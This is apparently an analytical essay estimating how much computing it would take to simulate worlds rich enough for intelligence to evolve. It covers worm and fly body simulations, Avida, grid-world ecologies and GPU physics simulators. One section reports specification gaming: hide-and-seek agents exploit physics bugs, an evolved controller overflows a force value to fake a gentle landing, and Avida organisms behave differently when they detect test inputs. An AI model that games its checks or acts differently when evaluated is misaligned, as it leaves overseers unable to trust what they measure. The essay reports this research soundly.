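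The reported run times are compatible with an estimate this large. An experimental version of Sibernetic for Apple's graphics chips takes about 2.7 milliseconds to compute each step. If that timing applies to a full-sized worm and each step covers 20 microseconds, one simulated second takes 135 seconds to compute. A basic chip of this family peaks at about 2.6×10^12 FLOP/s, so a simulated second would take at most about 3.5×10^14 FLOP. Earlier versions were far slower. Gizmodo reported that the team's first test took 72 hours to compute a third of a second of movement, with no neurons attached.

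Memory would also be a problem at this level of detail. Storing each particle's position and velocity takes about 2.4 megabytes per worm, or 2.4×10^27 bytes for 10^21 worms. Even with this much detail, Palyanov and Khayrulin's model leaves out realistic soil, bacterial food and obstacles, and the worm's body stays the same size throughout. The worm could not eat, grow or reproduce, all of which evolution requires.

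### Cheaper worms

OpenWorm set out to reproduce a real animal. Asterisk magazine describes a demanding standard for such work, under which a simulated nematode should react to a poke or a light just as a real one would. A rerun of evolution doesn't need to meet that standard. Its bodies only have to work well enough for some to do better than others, so Sibernetic probably uses much more computation than a rerun would need.

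Palyanov and Khayrulin discuss two alternatives that need less computation. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, builds the body from 3,341 small tetrahedra that meet at 984 points, and gives it 96 muscles. It applies thrust and drag directly to the body's surface instead of simulating the water, which is a reasonable approximation for an animal this small and slow. It runs in real time at 30 frames per second. Assuming 500 operations per tetrahedron in each of ten passes per frame, the body takes about 5×10^8 FLOP/s.

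The other is a two-dimensional model by Boyle, Berri and Cohen, made of rods and springs, with only about 150 variables. It runs in seconds on one ordinary processor. At ten operations per variable and 1,000 steps per simulated second, it would take 1.5×10^6 FLOP/s. The model is flat, so the worm can't roll over and its body has no inside. Even so, the body would take 150 times as much computing as the brain in Cotra's estimate.

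Part of the reason is that Cotra's brain model is so simple. The realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, so 302 such neurons would take 3.6×10^8 FLOP/s. The table compares the three bodies with both kinds of brain, using the rough estimates above for the bodies' operation counts.

| Body model | Body (FLOP/s) | Ratio to Cotra's brain (10^4 FLOP/s) | Ratio to 302 realistic neurons |
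|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rods and springs | 1.5×10^6 | 150 | 0.004 |
| BAAIWorm | 5×10^8 | 50,000 | 1.4 |
| Sibernetic | 1.5×10^13 | 1.5×10^9 | 40,000 |

Using realistic neurons makes the body's computation much smaller relative to the brain's, but only by increasing the brain's. The brains of 10^21 worms would then take 3.6×10^45 FLOP over 10^16 seconds, more than four orders of magnitude above Cotra's total of 10^41. Keeping her total requires keeping her simple brains, and then even the flat body would take most of the computation. With those brains, the total for brains and bodies is about 1.5×10^43 FLOP using the flat body and about 1.5×10^50 using Sibernetic.

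A programmer could use less computation than the flat model does by treating a worm as a dot that moves around a grid. Whether anything intelligent could evolve from dots depends on how rich a world intelligence needs to evolve, and we can't determine that from the amount of computation the physics takes.

### A fly that walks and flies

The fruit fly has a much larger brain than the worm, and researchers have timed a simulation of its body. For *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (2025), Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues scanned a female fly under a microscope and modeled her body as 67 rigid parts in MuJoCo, a physics program that roboticists often use. The joints allow 102 independent movements. The wings beat about 200 times a second, so the program needs time steps of about 0.1 milliseconds to follow them.

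Vaxenburg and colleagues treated each wing as a thin ellipsoid and calculated the forces on it, mainly lift and drag, from its shape and motion at each instant. The program stores nothing about the air, so it doesn't have to simulate swirls or gusts. The team adjusted the strength of the forces until the model could hover steadily, and it still flew well when they varied those settings by 20%.

On one core of an Intel Xeon processor, simulating the physics of 10 milliseconds of flight took 55.5 milliseconds, and 10 milliseconds of walking took 23.2. Such a core can perform at most about 4×10^10 FLOP/s at its base clock speed, so simulating the body requires at most about 2×10^11 FLOP per simulated second of flight and 10^11 per simulated second of walking. Physics programs usually run well below a processor's peak, so the true figures may be lower by a factor of ten or more.

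The fly's wiring diagram has over 140,000 neurons, according to Asterisk. A very simple neuron model takes 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, so simulating the brain would take about 1.4×10^8 FLOP/s. Simulating the body takes up to about 700 times as much computing as the brain when the fly walks and 1,600 times as much when it flies. If MuJoCo reached a tenth of the processor's peak, the ratios would be about 70 and 160.

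The full run times can't be used to compare the computing needs of a fly's brain and body. With the neural network that controls the fly and the training software included, simulating 10 milliseconds of flight took 421.5 milliseconds, and physics accounted for only 13% of that time. For walking, physics accounted for 34%. The rest of the time includes a good deal of software overhead, and the controller is a small artificial network that doesn't resemble a fly's 140,000 neurons.

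The simulated fly also relies on shortcuts that would be harder to use in evolution. Vaxenburg and colleagues folded the wings while training it to walk and froze the legs while training it to fly. More importantly, they tuned the air forces for a fly that already exists. Evolution would produce wings of other shapes, and a formula that works for one wing might let a design succeed that could never fly in real air. Their timed runs also left out vision. In separate tasks the fly had two eyes of 32 by 32 pixels, and a program has to draw the scene for each eye repeatedly.

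### How the ratio changes with brain size

Simulating a body doesn't take less computation because the animal has a small brain. The next table applies three levels of body physics to three brains: 10^6 FLOP/s (close to the flat worm), 10^11 (close to the ceiling for the walking fly) and 10^13 (close to Sibernetic). The figure for the human brain is Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s. Each entry is an environment ratio that leaves out the shared world.

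| Animal | Brain (FLOP/s) | Body at 10^6 FLOP/s | Body at 10^11 FLOP/s | Body at 10^13 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 10^4 | 100 | 10^7 | 10^9 |
| Fruit fly | 10^8 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10^5 |
| Human | 10^15 | 10^-9 | 10^-4 | 0.01 |

Even the most computationally demanding body in the table adds only 1% to the computing needed for a human brain. Adding a private copy of Minecraft would add another 0.05%. Cotra's expectation that brains need most of the computing is therefore reasonable for an agent with a human-sized brain, but it is wrong for nematodes, which do nearly all the computing in her evolution anchor. A body simulated at 10^11 FLOP/s takes as much computing as a brain with around 100 million simple neurons, slightly more than a mouse has.

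The mix of animals matters for the same reason. The computation needed for brains depends on the number of neurons, while the computation for bodies depends mostly on the number of animals. Suppose a simulation left out the worms and kept Shulman and Bostrom's 10^19 insects, each with a fly's brain and a body at 10^11 FLOP/s. The bodies would take 10^30 FLOP/s, compared with 10^32 for the worms' bodies. The brains would take 10^27 FLOP/s, a hundred times Cotra's figure, because she did not count insects. The environment ratio would fall from 10^7 to 1,000, and the total from 10^48 to 10^46 FLOP.

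The table gives a human body no more parts than a fly's or a worm's, which lowers the estimates for large animals. That is reasonable for bones and joints, because a thigh bone can be one rigid piece whatever its size, but soft tissue simulated at a fixed level of detail needs more particles in a larger body. A 70-kilogram person weighs as much as 2×10^10 of OpenWorm's nematodes, so a human body built from particles as small as Sibernetic's would take about 3×10^23 FLOP/s. That is 3×10^8 times what simulating the brain takes, not far below the ratio for the worm.

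Another commenter on Sempere's post objected to the division between neurons and environment, because simple organisms process a great deal of information in cells that aren't neurons, and gave the immune system as an example. An adult *C. elegans* has 959 cells outside its reproductive tissue. At 1,000 FLOP/s per cell, the same as for a simple neuron, simulating them would take about 100 times as much computing as Cotra's worm brain. A person has some 30 trillion cells, most of them red blood cells, and simulating them all at the same rate would take about 30 times as much computing as the human brain. If evolution needs that kind of detail, the body's share of the computing is no longer small, even for an animal with a large brain.

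## How rich must a world be for intelligence to evolve in it?

Moving dots around a grid takes almost no computing, while simulating every cell in an animal's body can take more than simulating its brain. To choose a level of detail between these, a programmer would have to know which features of the real world were necessary for intelligence to evolve, and nobody knows that. Most of the debate rests on general arguments, but some experiments with artificial evolution are relevant.

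### The case for a rich world

Animals in a simple world eventually run out of problems to solve. If simulated animals compete only at noughts and crosses, perfect play will evolve quickly, and after that no mutation can improve on it. Go would take much longer to master, but selection for winning at Go might produce animals that are good at Go and nothing else. Shulman and Bostrom similarly note that chess programs beat people at chess with algorithms that don't adapt easily to other tasks.

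A programmer might also leave out something that matters. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This worked because wire bends and keeps its new shape. In a simulation where every object is rigid, no animal could make a hook, so no animal would gain anything from being able to think of one. Stone splits into sharp pieces, wood burns, and dropped seeds grow into plants. A programmer has to add each of these possibilities by hand or simulate materials in enough detail that they follow from the physics.

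We also can't assume that a simplified Earth would work just because the real one did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. They allow that the Earth's geology, or even the laws of physics, could be unusually favourable to intelligence compared with the worlds programmers might simulate.

These arguments are about the variety of things an animal can do in its world, and variety doesn't always take much computing. Go has only a few rules, but it has held people's interest for thousands of years. Nor do the arguments imply that the world has to be simulated atom by atom. A program can represent a bending wire with a few dozen segments and a rule for when they stay bent.

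### Worlds designed to reward reasoning

Shulman and Bostrom prefer a designed world to a copy of nature because natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before an ability to learn can benefit them. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. A programmer could remove these obstacles and give the animals intelligence tests that gradually become harder.

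This is plausible, but it replaces a computing problem with a design problem. The programmer has to find a series of tests that leads from something like a worm to something like a person without a gap too wide for random mutations to cross. The tests also have to reward general reasoning rather than tricks that work only on those tests. At least one such series arose in nature, but it is unclear how hard it would be to design another, and no amount of computing power would guarantee success.

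Using a short test to measure fitness could save a great deal of computing when simulating a human brain. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating the brain for an hour-long test takes 3.6×10^18 FLOP, while simulating it for the first 32 years of life takes about 10^24, roughly 300,000 times as much.

A newborn would fail an intelligence test, because much of human intelligence is an ability to learn, and a test of that ability has to give the animal time to learn something. Shulman and Bostrom seem aware of this. Earlier in the same discussion, they write that the fitness function is typically the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation, and that for AI it plausibly has to include brain development, learning and cognition. Testing animals early could still save computation if a short childhood is enough, but the saving depends on how short it can be.

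Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, worked with simulated bodies that had to learn to move. They say the two main obstacles to such work are the enormous number of possible bodies and the time it takes to evaluate each body's fitness by letting it learn over its lifetime.

Even if shorter tests work, they don't lower the environment ratio, because simulating an animal for an hour instead of a year reduces the computation for its brain and its world by the same factor. Lowering the ratio requires a simpler world.

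### Other minds as the environment

The hardest problem our ancestors faced may have been dealing with other members of their own species. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly for social life, where each animal has to predict rivals and allies who are trying to predict it. This view is now known as the social brain hypothesis. Robin Dunbar supported it in 1992 by showing that primates that live in larger groups tend to have a relatively larger neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain.

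If this is right, Cotra's estimate already includes much of the relevant environment, because a rival's brain counts as neural compute. Simulating that brain once provides both a competitor and an environment for every animal it meets. This competition is also less likely than noughts and crosses to run out of new problems, since each improvement in one animal makes life harder for the others.

Evidence for the social account is mixed. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than measures of social life. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because they must remember where and when fruit ripens. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner fitted a mathematical model of brain growth to human data. In the best fit, ecological problems made up 60% of the challenges, cooperation with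 others 30% and competition between groups 10%. Competition between individuals, which is central to Humphrey's account, seemed unimportant.

Octopuses also don't fit the social account well. They mostly live alone, yet Shulman and Bostrom credit them with memory, visual communication and tool use. Our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so their intelligence evolved separately from ours, apparently without much social interaction.

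The choice between social and ecological accounts has a limited effect on the computing estimate. A program can represent a forest of fruit trees as a map with a ripening date for each tree, which takes very little arithmetic. Simulating an animal that cracks nuts, shapes stone or bends wire takes much more, because the results depend on how materials behave. Social life also needs some physical world, because animals fight over food and have to see or hear each other. A programmer could reduce all of this to an abstract bargaining game, but would again have to guess whether the game was rich enough for intelligence to evolve.

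The social account also concerns a late and brief part of the history that Cotra counts. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10 million. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain over two million years, a generous allowance because early human brains were smaller, the total is:

10^7 people × 10^15 FLOP/s × 6×10^13 seconds = 6×10^35 FLOP

That is less than a hundred-thousandth of Cotra's 10^41. For brains this large, even a body as detailed as OpenWorm's adds only about 1%, so leaving out the environment would hardly change the estimate at this stage. But a simulation that covered only these two million years would have to start with something close to an ape, and the social account explains little about how apes evolved from worms.

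### Why Ahuja and Schmidt gave up

Sempere had suggested working out the least detailed world in which we would expect intelligent life to evolve, then calculating what it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first step and stopped. They needed limits on how finely to simulate the world, how much of it to include and how long to run it, and they found no principled way to set any of them.

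They considered simulating only the details that humans, or whichever human ancestor had the sharpest senses, could perceive. But this would leave out microbes, which are too small to see and still shaped human evolution. A coarser simulation might also get the weather or the composition of the air wrong, and they did not know how to compensate for such errors.

The simulated area could be reduced to an isolated dome or a smaller planet. However, conditions inside a dome depend on what happens outside it. A smaller planet has fewer and smaller habitats and holds fewer organisms, so useful mutations arise less often. Changing the habitats frequently might make up for the lost variety, but someone would have to decide how often and how drastically to change them.

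They noted that evolution seems to have had long periods in which little changed, and even more in which nothing relevant to intelligence changed. A simulation could cover less time by skipping these periods, but skipping them safely would require knowing when the important steps happened, including any that left no obvious trace.

More hours might have produced better guesses, but Ahuja and Schmidt also came to think that the project defeated its own purpose. The evolution anchor is persuasive because it rests on something that happened, while a smaller estimate based on a minimal world would rest on "what we speculate it could possibly take".

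That objection is a strong reason to doubt that a minimal world would guarantee intelligence, but a weaker reason not to study how rich a world must be. Cotra's figure also involves a judgement about what to count, and experiments can test some of the guesses. Ahuja and Schmidt posted their work as an unpolished draft and described it as part-time work over two months, so their failure doesn't show that nobody could do better.

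### Evolving logic in Avida

The clearest experiments use a program called Avida, in which the organisms are small computer programs that copy their own code. Copying errors produce mutations. The organisms have no physical space to move through and no food. They compete for processing time, and can get more of it by reading strings of 32 binary digits and outputting the result of a logical operation on them.

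In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started populations with an organism 50 instructions long that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. Organisms received extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and marks every position where they match. The only built-in logic operation was NAND, and EQU requires at least five NAND operations in the right combination. The shortest program the team could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

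EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when every function was rewarded, with larger rewards for harder ones. Lenski and colleagues then removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, testing 10 populations under each of 36 combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, and at least once under every combination. It never evolved when it was the only function rewarded.

So the organisms needed some simpler problems to solve along the way, but no particular one. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about leaving out a crucial feature, because if an ability can evolve by many routes, omitting one may do little harm. The Avida results don't show whether human intelligence also had many routes.

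The routes were also hard to predict. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, a mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had this version of the code. The next mutation in the line produced EQU, and when the team reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. A programmer who tried to save computation by deleting every variant that got worse would have deleted this one before it led to EQU.

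Lenski and colleagues chose the series of problems themselves, as Shulman and Bostrom propose a programmer should. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested whether other organisms could supply the problems instead. They gave no extra reward for harder functions. In half of the populations they added parasites, which were also self-copying programs. A parasite could infect a host only if it performed at least one of the host's logic functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time.

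The hosts could escape by switching to functions the parasites lacked. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

| Rewards | Parasites | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine functions, more for harder ones | No | 23 of 50 |
| One or two simpler functions unrewarded | No | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | No | 0 of 50 |
| No extra reward for harder functions | No | 0 of 50 |
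| No extra reward for harder functions | Yes | 17 of 50 |

Hosts became most complex when their parasites could evolve in response to them. Zaman and colleagues took the mix of parasites from halfway through each run and held it constant while new hosts evolved. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than those whose parasites could respond. Replaying the changes in the parasites from an earlier run gave a similar result. In another version, the team kept only one resistant host and then one successful parasite at each step, and the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. A varied population of parasites can still infect types of host that have become rare, so hosts can't return to an old defence and have to find new ones.

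Evidence from Avida counts against the idea that a designer can easily tell which parts of nature to leave out. Shulman and Bostrom list the arms race between parasites and immune systems as an example of wasted selection, but in Avida an arms race with parasites drove much of the evolution of complex functions. The cases aren't quite alike, because Avida's parasites attack through the same functions that hosts use to compute, while how well a host reasons makes little difference to most real parasites. Still, someone who set out to evolve the logic function EQU in Avida and removed the parasites as irrelevant would have removed much of what caused it to evolve.

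Simulating other organisms does not always count as neural compute. Real parasites are often microbes with no neurons, so simulating them would add to environment compute even though they are living opponents.

Avida's world takes very little computing apart from the organisms. It mostly has to supply strings of digits, check the answers and track which organism copies what. Zaman and colleagues ran populations for 500,000 time units, with each organism executing an average of 30 instructions per unit, or 15 million instructions per place in the population. Cotra had this kind of abstract environment in mind when she suggested that some worlds might be rich and still take almost no computing.

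But once a population performs all nine functions, the environment offers nothing further to discover until somebody writes a tenth. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which organisms evolved in environments where good decisions depended on past experience. Organisms in one population evolved a way to count their steps, although counting helped their fitness only indirectly. So adding a new kind of problem can lead to a new kind of ability, including one that the programmers didn't directly reward. Counting steps is still far from anything like general reasoning.

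### Rough ground and hide-and-seek

Gupta and colleagues simulated creatures whose bodies evolved different arrangements of limbs. Each creature then had to learn to control its own body. Some lived on flat ground, others on rough ground, and others on rough ground where they also had to push an object to a target. Bodies that evolved in the more complex environments made new tasks easier to learn.

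They also found that evolution favoured bodies that learned faster, so skills that early ancestors acquired late in life appeared earlier in their descendants. Biologists had long suspected this, a version of the Baldwin effect. *More complex environments may be required to discover benefits of lifetime learning* (2024) suggests that an ability to learn may bring evolving robots no visible advantage if their surroundings are too easy. Selection can't favour an ability that makes no difference, so this would be a serious problem for a simulation meant to produce intelligence.

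These results support a richer world, but the experiment added only hills and a box to push, which is far from a realistic ecosystem. It also tested how bodies help learning, using a learning method the researchers supplied, so it doesn't show what kind of world would lead a better learning method to evolve.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI got a lot of variety out of a small world by adding opponents. Simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with boxes and ramps. They learned by trial and error from rewards for hiding or seeking, without artificial evolution. The team found six stages of strategy, each a response to the one before. For example, hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over them.

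Baker and colleagues did not reward agents for using boxes or ramps. As in Avida, opponents turned a simple set of objects into a series of harder problems. Baker and colleagues also compared competition with intrinsic motivation, in which an agent is rewarded for exploring, and found that competition led to skills much closer to those people care about. They give evidence that competition may also scale better as environments become more complex.

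But the six stages were not an open-ended series. The world contains a limited number of objects, and after enough play each side could counter most of what the other could do with them. Opponents can make fuller use of the possibilities in a world, but they can't add new ones, such as bending a wire when the program contains only rigid blocks.

### When creatures exploit the simulator

Some of the hide-and-seek agents' best moves exploited flaws in the simulated physics. Seekers learned to move a box while standing on it, which let them ride over the walls of a shelter. OpenAI's researchers also saw seekers launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at an angle, and hiders push ramps out of the arena.

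Artificial evolution has a long history of exploiting errors in simulators. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, and he warned that they would inevitably find and exploit any error that let energy leak into the simulation, even a rounding error. In 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of other researchers published a collection of such cases. In one, a program that had been evolved to stop aircraft as they landed applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

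Errors in the simulated physics matter more for evolution than for an ordinary simulation. A weather model can contain a small error for years without much harm, because weather doesn't evolve to exploit it. In an evolving population, an organism that gets free energy from an error will have more offspring, and soon the whole population may depend on it. Over millions of generations, even a rare error is likely to turn up. The programmer can reduce errors by taking smaller time steps or checking for impossible movements, but both take more computing. A richer world has more rules that can interact badly, so preventing errors in it probably takes more computing still.

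Abstract worlds such as Go or binary logic have exact rules, so there are no rounding errors for a player to exploit. But an abstract fitness test can still go wrong. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each mutant separately and removing those that copied faster than their parents. Organisms soon evolved that did not copy themselves when they received the test's inputs, so they passed the test and kept copying quickly in the main population.

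Ofria's test resembles what Shulman and Bostrom suggest, a short test used instead of simulating a whole life. The shorter and more predictable the test, the more easily something can evolve that does well on it and nowhere else. Varying the test makes this harder, but it also adds back some of the variety that the short test was meant to avoid.

Exploits may not always prevent intelligence from evolving. Riding a box is quite clever, and intelligent animals in the real world also look for any regularity they can use. An exploit becomes a problem when it benefits an animal so much that no other ability gives it an advantage. For example, if animals could get unlimited energy by twitching, they would gain nothing from evolving eyes to find food.

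### Sixty thousand agents in a grid world

Recent experiments are much larger. Aaron Walsman's group at Harvard built a grid world in which agents have no goals beyond those needed to survive. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes runs with more than 60,000 agents on a map of about a million squares. It mentions two comparable earlier systems, which had at most 128 and 256 agents.

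Each agent has its own neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable parameters. Agents can turn, move, eat, rest, reproduce and, in some runs, attack. They need water, energy and biomass, the material that bodies are made of. When an agent has collected enough, it can produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its network. Agents have no memory and don't learn during their lives, so they can improve only through these alterations.

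The physics is very simple. Water flows downhill, energy grows on loose biomass, and the total amounts of water and biomass stay the same. When an agent dies, whatever it carried stays on its square.

The most informative experiment simulated a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that could sense only their own state and their own square sometimes wandered inland, failed to find their way back and died of thirst. Their bodies left biomass on the land, where the survivors couldn't reach it. In a typical run, this removed so much food from the water that the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

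Bejjani and colleagues then gave agents a compass. At first, biomass piled up inland as before. But at around 150,000 steps, some agents began going onto the land to eat and returning to the water to drink. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population lasted for the full two million steps. The team calls this behavior mining and counts it whenever the loose biomass on land falls at least 10% from its peak.

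The compass is four numbers, one for each direction. It takes almost no computing, yet it largely determined whether a useful behaviour evolved. This suggests that some of the richness an environment needs comes from what animals can find out about it rather than from how finely the program simulates it.

The layout of the land also mattered. On maps of 512 by 512 squares, agents with a compass mined in all four runs on an island, all four on an isthmus (a strip of land between two bodies of water), three of four beside a channel, and two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues think this is because an agent on an island or isthmus can always get back to water by walking straight east or west, while no rule that simple works beside a channel or around a lake. An agent with memory might have managed a lake more easily, so it's hard to say whether the agents were limited by their world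 or their brains.

In a separate experiment in open water, some agents could also see the seven-by-seven block of squares around them. They moved less, ate more, attacked less often and had larger populations than blind agents. About three quarters of their attacks killed something.

The size of the world made a difference too. With a compass, mining appeared in every run on maps of 256 by 256 squares or larger, but less reliably on smaller ones, where populations were more likely to die out. To check this, the team ran 32 more trials on a large map and 64 on a small one, and extinction was again rarer and slower on the large map. (The paper contradicts itself about timing. One sentence says that mining starts sooner on small maps, and another says that larger worlds speed it up, which fits the other results better.)

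Walsman's explanation (John 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*) is that a large population is less likely to be wiped out by something bad early on, which leaves time for useful behaviours to become established. On this account, the large map helps because it can feed many agents. If so, the extra computing goes to simulating more brains as well as more land, so a larger world of this kind need not have a higher environment ratio.

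In these experiments, a researcher can compare worlds by adding a compass, removing the parasites or flattening the hills, and seeing which behaviours still evolve. The features that seem to help are a series of increasingly difficult problems, opponents that also evolve, useful senses, and enough room for a large population. Fine-grained physics isn't among them, but these studies didn't really test it, because all their worlds were fairly coarse.

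We can't tell whether any of these worlds would be enough for general intelligence, since nothing in them has come close to it. According to John, Walsman does not present the work as a new way to build AI in the near term. He asks whether a virtual octopus or bird would need an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one, and answers, "We don't know yet."

The experiments have also been tiny by the standards of the evolution anchor. At two operations per parameter, the brains in the largest of these runs performed at most about:

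60,000 agents × 50,000 FLOP per step × 2 million steps = 6×10^15 FLOP

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is more than 10^25 times as much. The failure of grid worlds to produce an octopus with so little computation is therefore little evidence that they are too simple to do so.

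## How much computing do simulated worlds take in AI training today?

Cotra expected models to take most of the computing in training, partly because she thought agents and game engines then took roughly equal amounts. The amounts were roughly equal in one well-known system of the time, but another used far less computing for the game than for the agent. In training today's language models, the environment takes a very small share of the operations, though it can take a good deal of time and money.

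### What to count

Most training in simulated worlds uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The work goes round in a loop:

1. The simulator advances the world by one step and passes the result to the network.
2. The network chooses an action.
3. After many such steps, the training program uses the recorded actions and rewards to update the network's parameters.

The first step is environment compute and the other two are neural compute, but few teams count the operations in either. Most report the amount of hardware, the elapsed time or the cost instead. These measures can produce very different results because environment and neural compute often run on different hardware. Ordinary processors are good at running complicated code with many branches, such as a game engine. Graphics chips do far more arithmetic per second, but only when they can apply the same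 instructions to a lot of data at once, as in a neural network.

OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is a good example. In 2018 OpenAI trained it on 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips. In processor-hours, that is 500 to 1. The peak operations are much closer, taking round figures of 4×10^10 FLOP/s for a core and 10^13 for a chip:

- Cores: 128,000 × 4×10^10 = 5×10^15 FLOP/s
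- Graphics chips: 256 × 10^13 = 2.6×10^15 FLOP/s

So the environment ratio was at most about 2, and probably lower, because the cores also ran the agents that were playing, and game code rarely gets near a core's peak speed. The cores may have cost about five times as much as the chips, assuming one cent an hour for a core and one dollar for a chip (both rough guesses at cloud prices of the time).

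DeepMind's AlphaStar used much less computing for its game than for its network. For each agent in training, DeepMind ran 16,000 matches of StarCraft II at once on the equivalent of about 4,200 processor cores. The network ran and learned on specialised chips with a combined peak of about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s. At the same round figure per core, the processors could reach 1.7×10^14 FLOP/s, a ratio of about 0.01. Cotra's "same ballpark" therefore fits OpenAI Five but overstates the game's share for AlphaStar by perhaps a hundredfold.

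### Simulators on graphics chips

In both of those systems, processors ran the game and passed the results to other chips. Around 2021, researchers began to put the physics on the same graphics chip as the network. Isaac Gym, from the chipmaker Nvidia, and Brax, from Google, were early examples, and Madrona followed in 2023. Each runs thousands of copies of a small world side by side, which suits a graphics chip because every copy needs nearly the same arithmetic. Keeping the data on the chip also saves the time of copying it back and forth. *mjlab* (2026) describes a further saving, in which the program records the instructions for one simulation step and replays them so that the main processor doesn't have to issue each one again.

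Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, timed several of these programs simulating the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in steps of a fiftieth of a second. They used one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. MuJoCo Warp, a recent version of the MuJoCo physics program for graphics chips, ran 8,192 copies of the robot at a combined 390,000 or so steps per second, nearly 8,000 times real time. Ordinary MuJoCo, running eight copies on the computer's main processor, reached 8,296 steps per second, so the graphics chip was almost 50 times as fast. With only one robot, the processor was about three times as fast as the graphics chip.

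Published simulation speeds are hard to compare. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, gives 150,000 steps per second for Isaac Gym and over 900,000 for its successor, Isaac Lab. The first figure is for simulation alone on one chip, while the second includes the network's learning and comes from eight chips of another kind. Speeds published under two names may also come from the same physics code, because Isaac Lab can now run some tasks through a newer engine called Newton, which uses MuJoCo Warp.

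In *GPUSimBench*, an independent comparison, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran seven simulators on one RTX 5070 card. They timed simulations of a robot arm making random movements and a stack of 27 cubes falling to the ground, with each step covering a hundredth of a second. To test accuracy separately, they rolled a steel ball down a ramp into 27 real wooden cubes, simulated the same collision, and measured how far the simulated cubes ended up from the real ones. The table gives results for six of the simulators.

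| Simulator | Robot arm (steps/s) | Falling cubes (steps/s) | Average error in the ramp test (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11.1 million | 22,000 | 4.8 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3.5 million | 166,000 | 4.2 |
| MJX | 1.9 million | 5,300 | 4.0 |
| Isaac Lab | 1.9 million | 472,000 | 5.4 |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 74,000 | 2.5 |
| Madrona | Not supported | 481,000 | 212 |

Genesis was the fastest with the arm, but about 500 times slower with the cubes. Piles are hard to simulate because each cube can touch several others, and the program has to find forces that work for all the contacts at once. A worm in soil poses a similar problem, since the grains around it touch both the worm and each other. The highest speeds in the table come from simulating a single machine with few contacts, so they are a poor guide to how fast a program could simulate an animal in its habitat.

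Madrona simulated the cubes fastest but was by far the least accurate. Its cubes had too little friction and kept sliding, so a population evolving in that world would adapt to ground with hardly any friction. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to how Madrona's solver worked in their setup, so another version might do better. The tests also left out soft bodies, fluids and vision, all of which matter to most animals.

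Some of the speed comes from simplifying the world to suit the chip. According to *MuJoCoUni* (2026), these simulators usually need their models, contacts and data arranged so the hardware can process them efficiently, which can limit the features the simulators support. A constantly changing world, where animals grow, die and leave remains, is harder to run as thousands of identical copies.

### How hardware changes the share of time

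*FALCON-S* (2026) presents a simulator for aircraft that fly close to the ground. The simulator runs at 19.5 million steps per second with 16,384 copies on a graphics chip, compared with about 10,000 steps per second on a 16-core processor. On the graphics chip, simulation takes under 10% of the elapsed training time, and updating the network takes most of the rest.

Suppose simulation takes the full 10% of the elapsed time. If the same simulation ran on the 16-core processor, about 2,000 times more slowly, it would take more than 99% of the time, even though the physics would need roughly the same number of operations. The share of time spent on simulation therefore depends on the hardware as well as on the complexity of the simulated world.

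### A humanoid and its network

The G1 timings can be used to estimate the environment ratio in operations. Al-Hafez and colleagues did not count operations, so the figures below are estimates based on the speed of the hardware.

One processor core simulated the robot at 1,126 steps per second. At 50 steps per simulated second, that is about 22 times real time. A core of that processor can perform at most about 9×10^10 FLOP/s, so:

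9×10^10 FLOP/s ÷ 22 ≈ 4×10^9 FLOP per simulated second, at most

The graphics chip gives a looser upper bound of about 10^10. Since physics programs usually run well below a processor's peak speed, 10^9 is a reasonable round figure for the body, though even that may be several times too high. This figure is far below the upper bound of 10^11 for simulating the fly's walking, partly because the fly's small, fast parts need much shorter time steps.

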